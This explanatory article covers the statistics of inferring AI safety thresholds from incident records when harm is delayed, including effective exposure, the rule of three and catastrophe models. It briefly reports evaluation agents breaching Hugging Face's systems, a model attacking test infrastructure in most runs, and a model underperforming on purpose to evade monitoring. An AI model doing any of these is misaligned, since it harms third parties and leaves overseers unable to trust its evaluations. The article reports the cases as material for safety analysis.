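# Inferring AI safety thresholds from incident records when serious harm is delayed

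## What it means to infer a safety threshold from an incident record

A safety threshold is the level of exposure, scale or capability above which serious harm becomes unacceptably likely. Engineers set thresholds for bridges, toxicologists for chemicals and, in recent years, AI developers for their models. An incident record is one kind of evidence for where a threshold lies. It is a dated collection of the known harms and near misses for a system or class of systems, where a near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. The record shows which levels people have tried and what harm has followed so far. It is often a good guide when harm is immediate, but when serious harm is delayed, a level can look safe because the harm has not happened yet.

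### The inference in its simplest form

Inferring a safety threshold from an incident record means reasoning that, because nobody recorded serious harm at any level tried, the threshold lies above the highest of those levels. This reasoning is fairly reliable for a bridge that has carried heavy lorries for years, since a bridge too weak for a load tends to fail while the load is on it.

Suppose a developer has released three generations of an AI model, each more capable than the last, and none has had a serious incident. The simple inference is that the threshold lies above the third generation. But suppose also that a model above the threshold causes harm that takes 18 months to appear.

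| Generation | Released | Serious incidents recorded | Use old enough to have shown the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months ago | None | The first 6 months |
| Second | 12 months ago | None | None |
| Third | 3 months ago | None | None |

The second generation may already lie above the threshold. At 12 months, its record would be empty with probability 1 whether the model was harmful or harmless. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the empty record therefore does not change the odds between the two. The first generation has been in use longer. If a harmful first generation was bound to cause harm by month 18, an empty record at month 24 rules out that it was harmful. The record therefore supports a threshold above the first generation, two steps lower than the simple inference put it. Where the delay varies or the harm strikes only some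 users, even the first generation's record gives a statistical bound, not proof.

That result needs qualifying, because the 18 months run from the event that causes the harm, and any use of the model may be such an event. Only use of the first-generation model, the least capable of the three, in its first six months is old enough for the harm to have appeared. Those 6 months are about 15 percent of the 39 months (24 + 12 + 3) that the three models have been on the market in total.

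Whether a record contains "no serious incident" also depends on how "serious" is defined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on expert talks in December 2025 by the AI governance organisation The Future Society, lists the European Union AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction that causes death or serious harm to health. The same 39 months could therefore contain many serious incidents under the European definition but none that meet OpenAI's.

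### Exposure, observation window, hazard rate and censoring

Exposure is how much people have used a system, counted in users, runs, miles or system-years. The observation window is the time between first exposure and the date someone reads the record. Exposure can be high even when the window is short. The third generation might gather more users in three months than the first did in two years, and a developer could then point to enormous exposure without a serious incident. That record would provide no evidence about a harm that takes 18 months to appear, because nobody would have been observed for more than three months, whether there were ten users or ten million.

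Outsiders may not know when a window opened. The Future Society notes that companies use increasingly capable models internally before public release, and that no outside rule requires them to document that use. Half a year of internal use would lengthen the third generation's window to nine months, which is still half of what the example requires.

The hazard rate is the chance of harm per unit of time among cases not yet harmed. If the rate is constant, every month without harm counts equally, and an analyst can pool months from many systems. In the example, the rate is zero at first and jumps at month 18. An analyst who estimates it from the second and third generations will get zero, which is correct for the months observed. The analyst goes wrong by assuming that later months will resemble them.

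Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that observation ends before a case has had time to show its outcome. If a medical study closes while a patient is still alive, the researcher records only that the patient survived at least that long. Likewise, the second generation's time to harm is "more than 12 months", and the third's is "more than 3 months". The simple inference wrongly treats both as finished cases with a good outcome. Waiting helps with any particular model, but it may never help with the newest one. The third generation will reach month 18 in 15 months, but if the developer keeps to its pace, a more capable fourth generation will be out by then, and its outcome will also be censored.

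### Latency, detection lag and reporting lag

The total delay before a harm enters the record has three parts. Latency is the time from the event that causes a harm to the harm itself. Detection lag is the time from a harm or breach to its discovery, and reporting lag is the time from discovery to an entry in the record. In the example, latency is 18 months. If people need four months to notice the harm and three more to report it, the total delay is 25 months. The first generation has been out for only 24 months, so the record cannot yet include this harm from any of the three models.

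Each part calls for a different remedy. No law or monitoring tool can shorten latency, so analysts must either wait or look for evidence that appears sooner, such as early signs or near misses. Monitoring, logs and outside audits can shorten detection lag. The Future Society reports that AI incidents currently surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation, and that investigators often cannot determine which system was involved or how someone had modified it. An incident cannot help locate a threshold between generations if nobody can tell which generation it belongs to.

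Reporting lag is largely due to incentives, because a company that discloses an incident risks reputational damage, legal liability and closer scrutiny from regulators. The Future Society's recommendations include mandatory reporting of severe incidents, voluntary channels for near misses, protection for whistleblowers and antitrust exemptions for firms that share safety information. These measures could be worthwhile but still do little about slow harms. In the example, instant reporting would cut the delay from 25 months to 22. The record could then include harm from two months of the first generation's use, but the other two models would remain untested.

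### Thresholds in use and thresholds in capability

The example treats the threshold as a level of capability, but a threshold can also be an amount of exposure. A companion chatbot might do no harm in one conversation and a great deal over a year of daily conversations, even if the model doesn't change. Limits on use address that risk. A model able to break into well-defended computers could do serious damage in a single run, so it needs safeguards before anyone runs it.

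An incident record is often not enough to separate the effects of a model's abilities from those of accumulated use. In the example, the most capable model also has the shortest history. If the first generation caused serious harm next month, we could not tell from the record alone whether the model's abilities or two years of accumulated use had caused it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a formula in which both quantities appear. For each route by which an attacker could misuse a model, they write expected yearly harm as

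E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. N behaves much like exposure, while P depends heavily on capability. A ceiling on expected harm therefore fixes no single level of capability: if the number of attempts doubles, the tolerable probability of success halves. They also multiply AI-enabled harm by a factor for the way a company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public programming interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and alter. A quiet record gathered under restricted access is thus weak evidence about the same model with its weights released.

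A sharp threshold may not exist. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 1 percent for the first generation, 2 percent for the second and 4 percent for the third. The risk rises without any abrupt change, so the threshold is wherever people decide the risk has become too high. They could not settle that from an incident record, however long it was. System safety engineers distinguish an attribute, which they measure, from a criterion, which is the standard for judging whether the measured value is safe. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI systems' adherence to ethical principles from 257 papers and found that many came without guidance for setting meaningful thresholds.

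### How AI developers set thresholds now

AI developers set their thresholds mainly by describing dangerous capabilities and testing for them before release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first develops a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It then describes the capability that would make that harm meaningfully more likely, and builds or adopts tests that indicate when a model may have reached it. OpenAI classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases existing risks, which requires safeguards before deployment, and as Critical if it brings a qualitatively new kind of threat, which requires safeguards even during development.

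Incident data has a small part in this scheme. A footnote calls past deployment an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may call for safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". OpenAI formally tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that its harms are felt immediately or cannot be remedied. A slow harm can therefore qualify only if it is irreversible.

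Other companies set their thresholds differently. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cybersecurity threshold.

For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026 as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from only a general instruction. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, disclosed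 between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

All of this evidence came before the release on 3 September, but an incident did influence OpenAI's precautions. In July, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra in none. The incident also led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but OpenAI left its April 2025 definition of Critical unchanged.

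Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, but in November the company was still grading models as High or Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts on an internal test, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The system card came 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, an 18-month delay would span about seven releases.

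At the end of November the company went further and proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. These, too, are capability thresholds, and setting them would not require an incident.

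The main advantage of tests is that they give results without an 18-month wait. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute ran both Astra models through its hardest simulated network attack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the models more initial access than the testers intended, but the gap between generations is still clear.

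Tests measure ability, though, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Its successor showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These findings give some reason to want evidence from actual use.

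### Proposals to set or refine thresholds from incident data

The Future Society argues most directly that incident monitoring can supply the evidence to identify, refine and enforce "red lines", limits that AI development and use must never cross. It wants governments to agree on these limits. Its report draws on a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law.

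It gives three reasons. Incidents show that a risk is real, which makes a red line more credible and governments more willing to act. They can also expose dangers nobody foresaw. General-purpose systems have too many uses and emergent abilities for anyone to list every unacceptable outcome in advance, so patterns of incidents can show where new limits are needed. Finally, a series of less serious incidents may be a sign that a system is approaching a limit.

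These reasons rest on incidents that have happened, and a serious harm from the second generation would be good evidence that the threshold lies at or below that generation's level. Inference from an absence of recorded harm is weak, but the proposal does not depend on it. Delay still makes evidence from actual harms less useful. If the first generation's harm had appeared at month 18, the second, more capable model would already have been in use for six months.

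The report warns that detecting serious incidents and then responding "may be structurally inadequate", however quickly people find them. Some participants held that deployers, the organisations that put AI systems into use, should anticipate plausible incidents, because certain harms spread quickly and nobody can undo them. Others replied that requiring this would be burdensome, speculative and politically hard to sustain. The Future Society says its recommendations gathered notable support but does not claim a consensus.

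Anterola and colleagues propose a more quantitative role for incident data. They argue that companies' thresholds differ so much and are so hard to audit that a firm with weak ones can claim to match its rivals, which puts pressure on everyone to lower standards. They would set a common minimum based on expected harm, using incident data among other evidence to estimate the terms of the expected-harm formula. They describe their current values for these terms as illustrative assumptions, to be replaced as better data arrives.

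An incident record can miss much of the harm. The researchers put worldwide cybercrime damage at roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that central estimate. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two totals cover different places and count different things, but a threshold based on reported losses alone would badly understate the harm. The researchers found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. Cybercrime is frequent, and much of its damage shows quickly; rarer and slower harms may provide almost no incidents from which to estimate a threshold.

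## What a record without serious incidents proves when harm is delayed

A record without serious incidents puts an upper limit on how harmful a system is likely to be, but it cannot show that the system is harmless. When harm is immediate, a simple formula gives this limit, and every case added to the record lowers it, but when harm is delayed, recent cases lower it very little or not at all.

### The rule of three

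Suppose a system causes serious harm in a proportion p of cases, where a case may be a patient, a flight or a deployment of an AI model. If the cases are independent, the probability that none of n cases shows harm is

(1 − p)^n

The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore

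p ≤ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no harm is observed in n cases, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without harm, the bound is 0.1 percent. At that rate, 3,000 cases would produce three harms on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5 percent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for keyhole operations. The article takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

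The rule assumes that every case has the same probability of harm, that cases are independent and that every outcome is already known. Prediction also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Independence is doubtful for AI models, because 3,000 deployments of one model run the same software and may share the same flaw. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software whose failures may cluster, as when a self-driving car makes several mistakes in a row after conditions suddenly change. They found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a long run without failure will eventually lower that confidence further. One explanation is that strongly correlated outcomes also produce long runs without failure, so the assessor may be seeing a single lucky streak.

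*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 percent means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a record this clean would be at most 5 percent. It does not mean that the rate is below the bound with 95 percent probability. That claim would require a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate before anyone sees the data. When the data contain no harms, the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. After 3,000 harmless cases, the uniform and Jeffreys priors, both standard ways to express ignorance, give average estimates of 1 in 3,002 and 1 in 6,002. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends a prior that uses all the available information. It adds that a cautious upper bound can cause problems in later calculations. One reason,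 given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds.

### Effective exposure

When harm is delayed, nobody yet knows the outcomes of recent cases, so n overstates the evidence. Let F(a) be the probability that a harm has appeared in the record by the time the case that caused it is a years old. F covers latency, detection lag and reporting lag together. A case of age a has then produced a recorded harm with probability p × F(a), and the probability of an empty record is the product of 1 − p × F(a) over all cases. For small p this is close to e^(−pE), where

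E = F(a₁) + F(a₂) + … + F(aₙ)

Setting the probability to 5 percent, as before, gives

p ≤ 3/E

E is the effective exposure, which is exposure weighted by F, the chance that any harm it caused would be visible by now. A case old enough to have shown any harm counts as one, and a case that began yesterday counts as almost zero. If half of all harms never reach the record, F levels off at 0.5, so even the oldest case counts as only half.

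Suppose a developer begins 3,000 deployments at an even pace over two years and has no serious harm on record at the end. Suppose also that any harm appears after an exponential delay with a mean of ten years, which means that a harm still pending has the same chance of appearing in each year. Then F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/10). A two-year-old deployment counts as 0.18 of a case. The average of F over ages from zero to two years is

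1 − (10/2) × (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.094

Only about 9.4 percent of the exposure counts, which leaves an effective exposure of 281 deployments and raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. At that bound, the deployments would have caused about 32 harms, and we would expect only three to have appeared so far.

| Delay before harm appears | Share of exposure that counts | Effective exposure | 95% upper bound on p |
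|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Mean of 1 year | 57% | 1,703 | 0.18% |
| Mean of 5 years | 18% | 527 | 0.57% |
| Mean of 10 years | 9.4% | 281 | 1.1% |
| Mean of 50 years | 2.0% | 59 | 5.1% |
| At least 3 years | 0% | 0 | None |

In the last row, harm takes at least three years to appear and no deployment is older than two years, so F is zero for every deployment and E is zero however many deployments the record holds. By year five, the original deployments would be between three and five years old. If the delay beyond the minimum is again exponential with a mean of ten years, 9.4 percent of their exposure would then count.

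### When use keeps growing

Successful products rarely gain users at an even pace. If the number of new deployments grows at a steady rate g, then at any time, most deployments are recent, and most of the harm they will cause has not yet appeared.

The long-run effect follows from the same average. Under steady growth, the number of deployments begun a years ago is smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ga), so ages follow the density g × e^(−ga). Let λ be one divided by the mean delay, so that F(a) = 1 − e^(−λa). The share of exposure that counts is the average of F over these ages:

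∫ g e^(−ga) (1 − e^(−λa)) da = 1 − g/(λ + g) = λ/(λ + g)

With a mean delay of ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. If deployments double every year, g is 0.69 and the share is 12.6 percent. If they double every six months, the share is 6.7 percent. A three-year minimum delay multiplies the share by e^(−3g). For yearly doubling, that factor is one eighth, which reduces the share to 1.6 percent.

Effective exposure grows with total exposure, so the bound on p tightens over the years, but effective exposure does not become a larger share of the total until growth slows. For every harm that has appeared, on average g/λ more are still to come from deployments already begun. With yearly doubling and a ten-year mean delay, about seven harms are pending for each visible one, and stopping all new deployments on the day of the first incident would not prevent them.

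### Harm that is rare and harm that is slow

These calculations take the delay as given, but analysts seldom know it for a new technology, and an early record cannot supply it. When every case is much younger than the mean delay, F(a) is approximately λa. The probability of an empty record is then about

e^(−pλ × total age)

A record without serious incidents limits only the product of p, the chance that a deployment eventually causes harm, and λ, which is one divided by the mean delay in years. The 3,000 deployments have an average age of one year, so the record covers 3,000 deployment-years and limits pλ to about 0.001 per year. A 1 percent chance of harm with a mean delay of ten years meets that limit, and so does a 5 percent chance with a mean delay of 50 years. The record is about equally likely in both cases, although the first eventually leads to about 30 harms and the second to about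 150. Adding more deployments of the same age lowers the limit on pλ but doesn't separate p from λ.

Even when a record contains some harms, analysts can only slowly distinguish a mean delay of ten years from a much longer one. If the mean delay is ten years, the rate at which new harms appear from a given group of deployments falls by about 18 percent over the first two years, because some of the pending harms have already appeared. With a much longer delay, the rate would hardly fall at all. By the usual two-standard-error test, an analyst would need well over a thousand recorded harms to tell the two patterns apart. Until the deployments are about as old as the delay is long, analysts have to estimate the delay from evidence outside the record, such as knowledge of how the harm arises.

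### Risk that rises with time in use

Some risks build up with use, like that of the companion chatbot that does harm only after a year of daily conversations. Engineers often describe such risks with the Weibull distribution. Its cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up from the start of use to time t, is

H(t) = (t/η)^k

where η sets the time scale and k the shape. The probability of harm by time t is 1 − e^(−H(t)). When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. When k is greater than 1, the rate rises with time. Moving from one year to ten multiplies the cumulative hazard by 10^k, whatever the value of η, which is 10 if k = 1 and 1,000 if k = 3.

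Suppose 3,000 people each use a product for one year and none comes to harm. The rule of three limits the cumulative hazard at one year to 0.001. Suppose also that cumulative hazard grows in proportion to time raised to the power k. If k is 1, the limit at ten years is 0.01, so at most about 1 percent of users come to harm by then. If k is 3, the limit is 1.0, and up to 63 percent could come to harm. No one can tell which value of k is right from a year of data with no harms.

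For this reason, totals such as "3,000 user-years without an incident" can mislead. Three hundred people observed for ten years also make 3,000 user-years. Their clean record would put an upper bound of about 1 percent on the risk of harm by year ten, whatever the value of k, because they were observed for all ten years. The two records are equivalent evidence about year ten only if the hazard rate is constant.

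### The limits of testing

Software engineers have long known that a clean record can prove little about very rare events, even when failures are immediately visible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as the one that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

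Littlewood and Strigini showed why testing and repair rarely achieve ultra-high dependability. In data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to find frequent faults early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Littlewood and Strigini attributed the difficulty to a shortage of information, which a better statistical model could not overcome. They concluded that no method then available could validate ultra-high dependability in complex software, even when assessors combined several kinds of evidence.

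Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long testers would wait to see a rare failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years.

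The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are about as safe as an average American driver. The American death rate is roughly one per 100 million miles, and the rule of three gives 300 million miles for that rounded rate. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

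A manufacturer could cover the same distance in one year with 1,250 cars. Testing many copies at once likewise shortens Butler and Finelli's test from a million years to 114, but this requires a constant failure rate, which delayed harm does not have. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that a failure probability that varies over time would require even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

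They also considered accelerated tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could cover the necessary inputs in 16 days for a program that receives one input a month, but would need more than a million years for a flight controller that receives ten a second. Acceleration is useful when risk depends on the number of inputs, but not when harm takes calendar time to develop, as with the slow effects of a product on its users.

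### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before it begins operating, and they can use that knowledge to reduce the amount of testing. But few could justify a complete prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this level". The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the most pessimistic conclusion.

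Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt matters. Suppose an assessor has 90 percent confidence that the chance of a mishap per mission is 10⁻⁷, and 10 percent doubt, in which case it could be 10⁻². The overall chance is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about whether the claim is correct. Safe operation reduces that doubt, because a system that fails once in a hundred missions is unlikely to complete a thousand without a failure.

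Prior confidence in a self-driving car's safety can substantially reduce the testing it needs. Suppose an assessor wants 95 percent probability that a car is at least as safe as the average driver, and already has 90 percent confidence that it is at least a hundred times safer. The most pessimistic prior gives a 90 percent probability that the car is exactly a hundred times safer and a 10 percent probability that it is slightly less safe than the average driver. The odds that the car is safe enough must then rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so a record without deaths must be 2.1 times as likely for the safe car as for the unsafe one. If the average driver's rate is one death per 100 million miles, that takes about 75 million miles without a death. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report 69 million, a quarter of the 275 million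 needed without prior knowledge.

Much therefore depends on whether the 90 percent is right. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such figures on simulation, on verification of simple safety subsystems and on how often similar systems judged fault-free turned out to be fault-free. Assessments made before operation can still be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

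The result is conservative only within the chosen statistical model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that which prior counts as pessimistic depends on the model, the observations and the claim being assessed. The standard model treats each mile or mission as a trial whose outcome is already known, which suits fatal crashes. Suppose instead that the car caused deaths after an exponential delay with a mean of ten years, and that the manufacturer gathered its miles evenly over two years. Only 9.4 percent of those deaths would be expected to have occurred by the end of the two years, so the manufacturer would need about 740 million miles instead of 69 million.

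If the length of the delay is also uncertain, a fully conservative assessor has to allow for a delay longer than the record. An operational record without serious incidents then leaves the assessor's confidence in the system's safety unchanged. The record can raise that confidence in a worst-case assessment only if other evidence limits how long the delay could be.

The quality of the log also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, assessors who try to use them conservatively may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their driving example, engineers often judge a monitor's decision to let the car proceed by what happened next on the road. A crash would show up within moments, but if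 a harm takes years to appear, a "success" in the log remains provisional for years.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop and colleagues use conservative inference to manage a rollout. They ask how much longer a system can operate before the probability of a mishap exceeds an accepted level, instead of requiring proof that it is safe for its whole life. They call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. Operation without mishaps extends the horizon, which justifies more operation, in a process they call "confidence bootstrapping".

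In its simplest form, the assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous fault at all. Otherwise it fails with some unknown probability q on each demand, where a demand may be a trip or a mile. After T demands without a mishap, the probability of completing U more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+U)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The method uses the value of q that makes this lowest. If P is 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the result is 0.94. The worst case is a fault that had about a 69 percent chance of staying hidden so far and has a 16 percent chance of staying hidden throughout the future period. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden in the future period too.

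In the researchers' example, a decision maker is 80 percent confident in a new car and wants 90 percent confidence that the test period will pass without mishap. Each period of safe operation then justifies three times as much further operation. One car driven safely for a month justifies driving three cars in the second month and nine in the third. After three months the fleet has accumulated 13 vehicle-months, enough to justify another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars.

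Growth shortens the horizon in calendar time. Suppose a clean record supports a forecast over five times as much operation as the record contains. After one year without mishaps, the horizon is five years for a fleet of constant size, but only about 1.45 years for a fleet that grows by the same number of cars each month. For a fleet that doubles every year, the horizon is ln 6/ln 2, or about 2.6 years, however long the clean record becomes.

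Bishop and colleagues' method assumes that the probability of failure stays the same, so any change to the vehicle needs separate evidence that it has not reduced safety. A single mishap destroys the accumulated confidence. A substantial probability that the system has no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine, but much less so for a car controlled by machine learning on public roads. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues instead start from confidence that the failure rate is very low, and use the simple method only for early operation. To have 95 percent confidence that a future period 100 times as long as the past one will be free of mishaps, the decision maker needs prior confidence of almost 95 percent.

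Delay weakens the method because the formula counts every completed demand as a success. In the test-car example, the oldest driving is three months old when the fleet reaches 13 vehicle-months. A harm that takes four months to appear could not have shown up by then, yet the formula would already have allowed the fleet to grow from one car to nine.

The error can be large. Suppose a constant fleet has operated for almost three years without mishap, P is 0.9, and any harm takes exactly three years to appear. For the next seven months, about a fifth of the past period, the method gives a probability of mishap of at most 0.7 percent. But no harm could have appeared yet, so the record is no evidence against the 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous. If the fleet is large enough for a dangerous system to cause harm early on, the true probability is close to 10 percent, about 14 times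 the method's upper limit. Replacing past operation with effective exposure would correct the error, provided the assessor knows how long the delay can be.

Slow expansion still limits how much harm is pending when the first case appears, and this benefit does not depend on the confidence calculation. With a mean delay of ten years, a fleet that doubles every year has about seven pending harms for each visible one, while a fleet that grows by 10 percent a year has about one.

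## When the threshold may already have been crossed

The rule of three and its extensions treat each deployment as a separate chance of harm. But some harms come as a single catastrophe after a whole system passes a certain level, possibly years later. Economists often use the Greenland ice sheet as an example. Beyond some amount of warming, its melting will speed up dramatically, but nobody knows where that point lies, and the ice responds so slowly that the world may have passed it decades ago. If no catastrophe has happened yet, either the present level is safe or a catastrophe is already on its way.

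In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Liski and Salanié (2026) show how to calculate the probability that a catastrophe is already on its way. They call this probability the legacy of the past.

### The legacy of the past

A planner controls a level Q, such as the stock of greenhouse gases or the number of people infected in an epidemic. If Q ever rises above a threshold S, it triggers a catastrophe. The planner does not know S, and F(x) now stands for the planner's prior probability that S lies below x. The planner cannot observe the trigger either. The catastrophe follows after an exponential delay with rate λ (again, one divided by the mean delay), and lowering Q in the meantime does not prevent it. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, and a skater who turns back before the ice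 breaks will be closer to the shore when it does.

Let M be the highest level reached by time t, and T(s) the time at which Q passed level s. There are two ways to reach time t without a catastrophe. The threshold may lie above M, which has probability 1 − F(M). Or it may lie at some s below M, in which case the catastrophe has been pending for t − T(s) years, and the chance that it has not yet occurred is e^(−λ(t − T(s))). The probability of no catastrophe by time t is therefore

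p = 1 − F(M) + ∫ e^(−λ(t − T(s))) dF(s), taken over all s below M

The legacy of the past is the share of p that comes from the second possibility:

π = 1 − (1 − F(M))/p

The longer no catastrophe occurs, the less likely it is that one is already pending, but each time the planner raises Q to a new level, a pending catastrophe becomes more likely. If π is the probability that a catastrophe is pending and λ is the yearly rate at which a pending catastrophe occurs, the chance of a catastrophe per year, given none so far, is λ × π. This chance remains positive even after the planner stops raising Q, because a catastrophe may already be pending.

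### Two histories that end at the same level

Suppose the threshold S is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the planner raises Q steadily from 0 to 0.5, and the mean delay is five years. Before looking at the record, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that Q has crossed the threshold.

If the rise took 2.5 years, the integral is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5))/0.5 ≈ 0.393. Then p is 0.893 and the legacy is 0.393/0.893, or about 44 percent. The clean record has lowered the probability by only six points, from 50 percent. If the rise took 12.5 years, the legacy is about 27 percent, because the planner tried most of the levels long enough ago for a catastrophe to have occurred by now. If the planner stops for five years after the 2.5-year rise, the legacy falls to about 22 percent. With no delay, the legacy would be zero in all three cases.

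Both histories reach 0.5, so the fast and slow rises are equally likely to cross the threshold. A planner who raised the level quickly and then waited until year 12.5 would have a legacy of about 10 percent, compared with 27 percent for the slow rise at the same date. The legacy is lower after the fast rise because every level has by then been tested for at least ten years.

The record is also more informative about low levels than about high ones. After the slow rise, the threshold has about a 6 percent probability of lying below 0.25 and about a 21 percent probability of lying between 0.25 and 0.5.

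These figures depend on the prior, but the record's effect can be separated from it. The fast rise without a catastrophe multiplies the odds of having crossed the threshold by 0.79, which is the average chance that a catastrophe triggered during the rise would still be pending. The slow rise multiplies them by 0.37. One minus this factor is the share of exposure that counts towards effective exposure. An analyst who began with a 10 percent probability of crossing by 0.5 would end with 8 percent after the fast rise and 4 percent after the slow one.

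### Two older approaches

Economists had modelled such catastrophes in two ways, and Liski and Salanié's model contains both as limiting cases. In the hazard-rate approach, the chance of catastrophe per year depends only on the current level, not on how the system reached it or how long it has stayed there. Liski and Salanié interpret this as assuming that the trigger has already happened, so the legacy is always 1. A planner can prepare for the catastrophe, and in many of these models can also delay it, but a long period without a catastrophe is never a reason for optimism.

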